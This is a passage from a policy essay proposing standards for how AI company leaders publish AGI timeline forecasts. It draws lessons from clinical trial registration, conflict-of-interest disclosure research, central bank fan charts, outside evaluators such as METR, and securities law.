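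Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a more detailed scheme in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Companies would tell the government about current and upcoming training runs and how they expect people to use their models. They would share information about dangers and safeguards more widely, with independent experts and with other developers that contribute their own. A forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive would fit the scheme well, but the public wouldn't receive it, so it wouldn't help the student.

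In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk about auditing AI companies, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Most AGI dates have the same problem, since an auditor can't check a forecast like "the next few years".

### What similar rules changed elsewhere

Medical researchers could once run a trial and publish whichever results looked best. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would reject new trials whose organisers had not registered them publicly before enrolling patients. A registry entry names the main outcome in advance. Between May and October 2005, as the rule took effect, the number of trials in the main US registry rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

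Registration may also have changed what researchers reported. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal. Ordinary care had also improved, making it harder for a new treatment to do better, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

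Many researchers ignored the rules when nobody enforced them. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that, of 147 properly registered trials published in 2008, 31% reported different main outcomes from the ones in the registry. A 2007 US law requires results from many trials to be posted within a year of the trial finishing. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported that only 41% of 4,209 such trials had met the deadline, and that the government had not fined anyone.

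Conflict-of-interest statements have a less encouraging record. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins with advice from others who had seen the jars more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20, or about $24 when the guessers knew about that incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Some advisers may have felt that disclosure gave them permission to exaggerate.

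Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict turned it down more often if they expected to disclose it. The head of an AI company can't easily avoid having one, but the company could ask forecasters who own none of its shares to produce its official timelines.

People also don't know how to weigh a disclosure. In a randomised trial at a medical journal by Leslie John and colleagues, telling reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest had no effect on how they rated the papers. In another experiment, by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors trusted industry-funded trials less even when the trials were rigorous. So a financial disclosure next to an AGI date might make people trust the date too much or too little, and the disclosure can't replace the other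 seven items.

Central banks come closest to publishing the kind of forecast proposed here. From 1996, the Bank of England showed its inflation forecast as a *fan chart*, with bands that widen as uncertainty grows, and it states the interest rate path the forecast assumes. Publishing forecasts can affect what others expect. Michael Ehrmann, Sylvester Eijffinger and Marcel Fratzscher found that private forecasters disagreed less when central banks were more open, though they may have been copying the central bank. But in his 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Ben Bernanke recommended dropping the fan charts, partly because the public paid them little attention.

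Central bankers can slant forecasts too. At the US Federal Reserve, the heads of regional banks take turns voting on interest rates. Peter Tillmann found that in the 1990s, non-voters who favoured higher rates tended to predict more inflation than their colleagues, and non-voters who favoured lower rates tended to predict less. The non-voters apparently used their forecasts to influence a decision they couldn't vote on. Each forecast was for a defined quantity, had a deadline and could be checked against an official statistic, so a standard format doesn't guarantee sincerity. But Tillmann could detect the slant because the Federal Reserve had kept each person's forecasts.

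### Who could apply the standard

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal norm | A speaker can adopt it today | People with something to hide won't |
| Journalists' checklist | Improves the claims most people hear | Speakers can choose friendlier outlets |
| Public registry | Preserves old numbers | Can't record what investors hear in private |
| Outside evaluator | Can compare public and private estimates | Usually needs the company's consent |
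| Legal duty | Can compel an answer | May produce evasive wording |

The AI Futures Project already follows most of the list voluntarily, so people who want readers to check their claims can adopt it as a personal norm. Reporters could ask everyone else what milestone they mean, how likely they think it is by the stated year, and what they said a year ago. The answers would take up only a sentence or two of a news story.

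A registry would need a way to make people use it. Medical journals could insist on registration because researchers need to publish, but a chief executive can post a date on social media without anyone's permission. Investors have more influence over executives, and a large fund could refuse to consider any AGI date that the company had not registered. This would also stop the company from privately giving that fund a different date.

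An outside evaluator could go further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information, including about trends in the pace of progress, but had no right to approve the final report. METR opened the report by stating whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. In reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR also tried to mark each place where it had relied on non-public evidence. Both practices would work well for the line in a timeline claim that covers undisclosed evidence.

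METR acknowledges that any company could have left this process silently before approving the use of its information. It also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. A similar evaluator could ask to see a company's internal AGI forecast and publish only whether it differs from the public one by more than, say, five percentage points. A company with a large gap would have a strong reason to leave silently, so the evaluator should announce in advance which companies are taking part.

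Independence may matter as much as access. In 2011, Jeffrey Frankel found that official budget forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average. Chile, which leaves key assumptions to panels of outside experts, had avoided the problem.

The heads of the leading AI companies have proposed several kinds of regulator that might enforce a legal duty. According to Axios, Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, Hassabis an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman an international forum led by the United States. Their proposals cover dangerous models, not forecasts. Hassabis's would be the easiest to adapt, because a standards body could start with a voluntary format for timeline claims and make it compulsory later.

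### Silence, false precision, rivals and lawyers

A company that has to publish its estimates may stop making them. The Federal Reserve offers some evidence on this. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that the staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed began publishing them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found more conformity too, but they also found that members came better prepared, and they thought the overall effect was good.

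The standard could reduce the incentive to stay silent by covering anyone who talks about timing at all. A company could say that it has no estimate, but its chief executive could not then tell investors that AGI is near. Companies also need estimates to plan data centres and safety work, and those that sign the EU's code of practice have to forecast dangerous capabilities anyway.

Precise numbers can also mislead. In 2025, METR found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, although they believed they had worked 20% faster. METR knew that people might conclude AI was useless, so it considered emphasising only the programmers' misjudgment, which was the more reliable finding. It decided that playing down a real result would depend too much on its own views being right. It put the slowdown in the title of its main chart and added as much context as would fit.

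After an earlier paper on the length of tasks AI can complete, METR learned that many readers had taken the trend to cover all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a computer can score. Readers could similarly overlook the definition of AGI behind a forecast such as "40% by 2032". Rounding to the nearest five percentage points and showing how much the forecasters disagree would help prevent false precision. Using vague words instead of numbers is no safer, as the IPCC's experience with "very likely" shows.

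Publishing a timeline can also inform rivals, even if the laboratory doesn't give its reasons. If a laboratory suddenly raised its probability of AGI by 2032 from 40% to 60%, competitors would guess that it had discovered something. Revising the estimate on a fixed quarterly schedule would make the timing less revealing, but the published numbers could be up to three months out of date. The laboratory would also have to withhold any newer estimate from investors until the next revision.

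Some people want rivals to learn far more than this. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would let each other see essentially all AI research so that they could agree to ban anything dangerous. A company that did this alone would be giving its work away, but it would lose much less by publishing three probabilities.

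Finally, the threat of lawsuits could lead companies to say only that AGI may or may not arrive. Any legal duty should therefore follow *Omnicare*, so that companies aren't punished for a sincere forecast just because it proves wrong. The law could instead penalise them for giving different numbers to different audiences, or for publishing numbers their leaders don't believe.

Legal protection could extend to honest forecasts that follow the standard format, including those made in initial public offerings, which current protection doesn't cover. This protection would exclude vague claims, so lawyers would have a reason to recommend precise ones. Buyers in these offerings would lose some of their right to sue over a bad forecast, but they might receive forecasts that companies now leave out.
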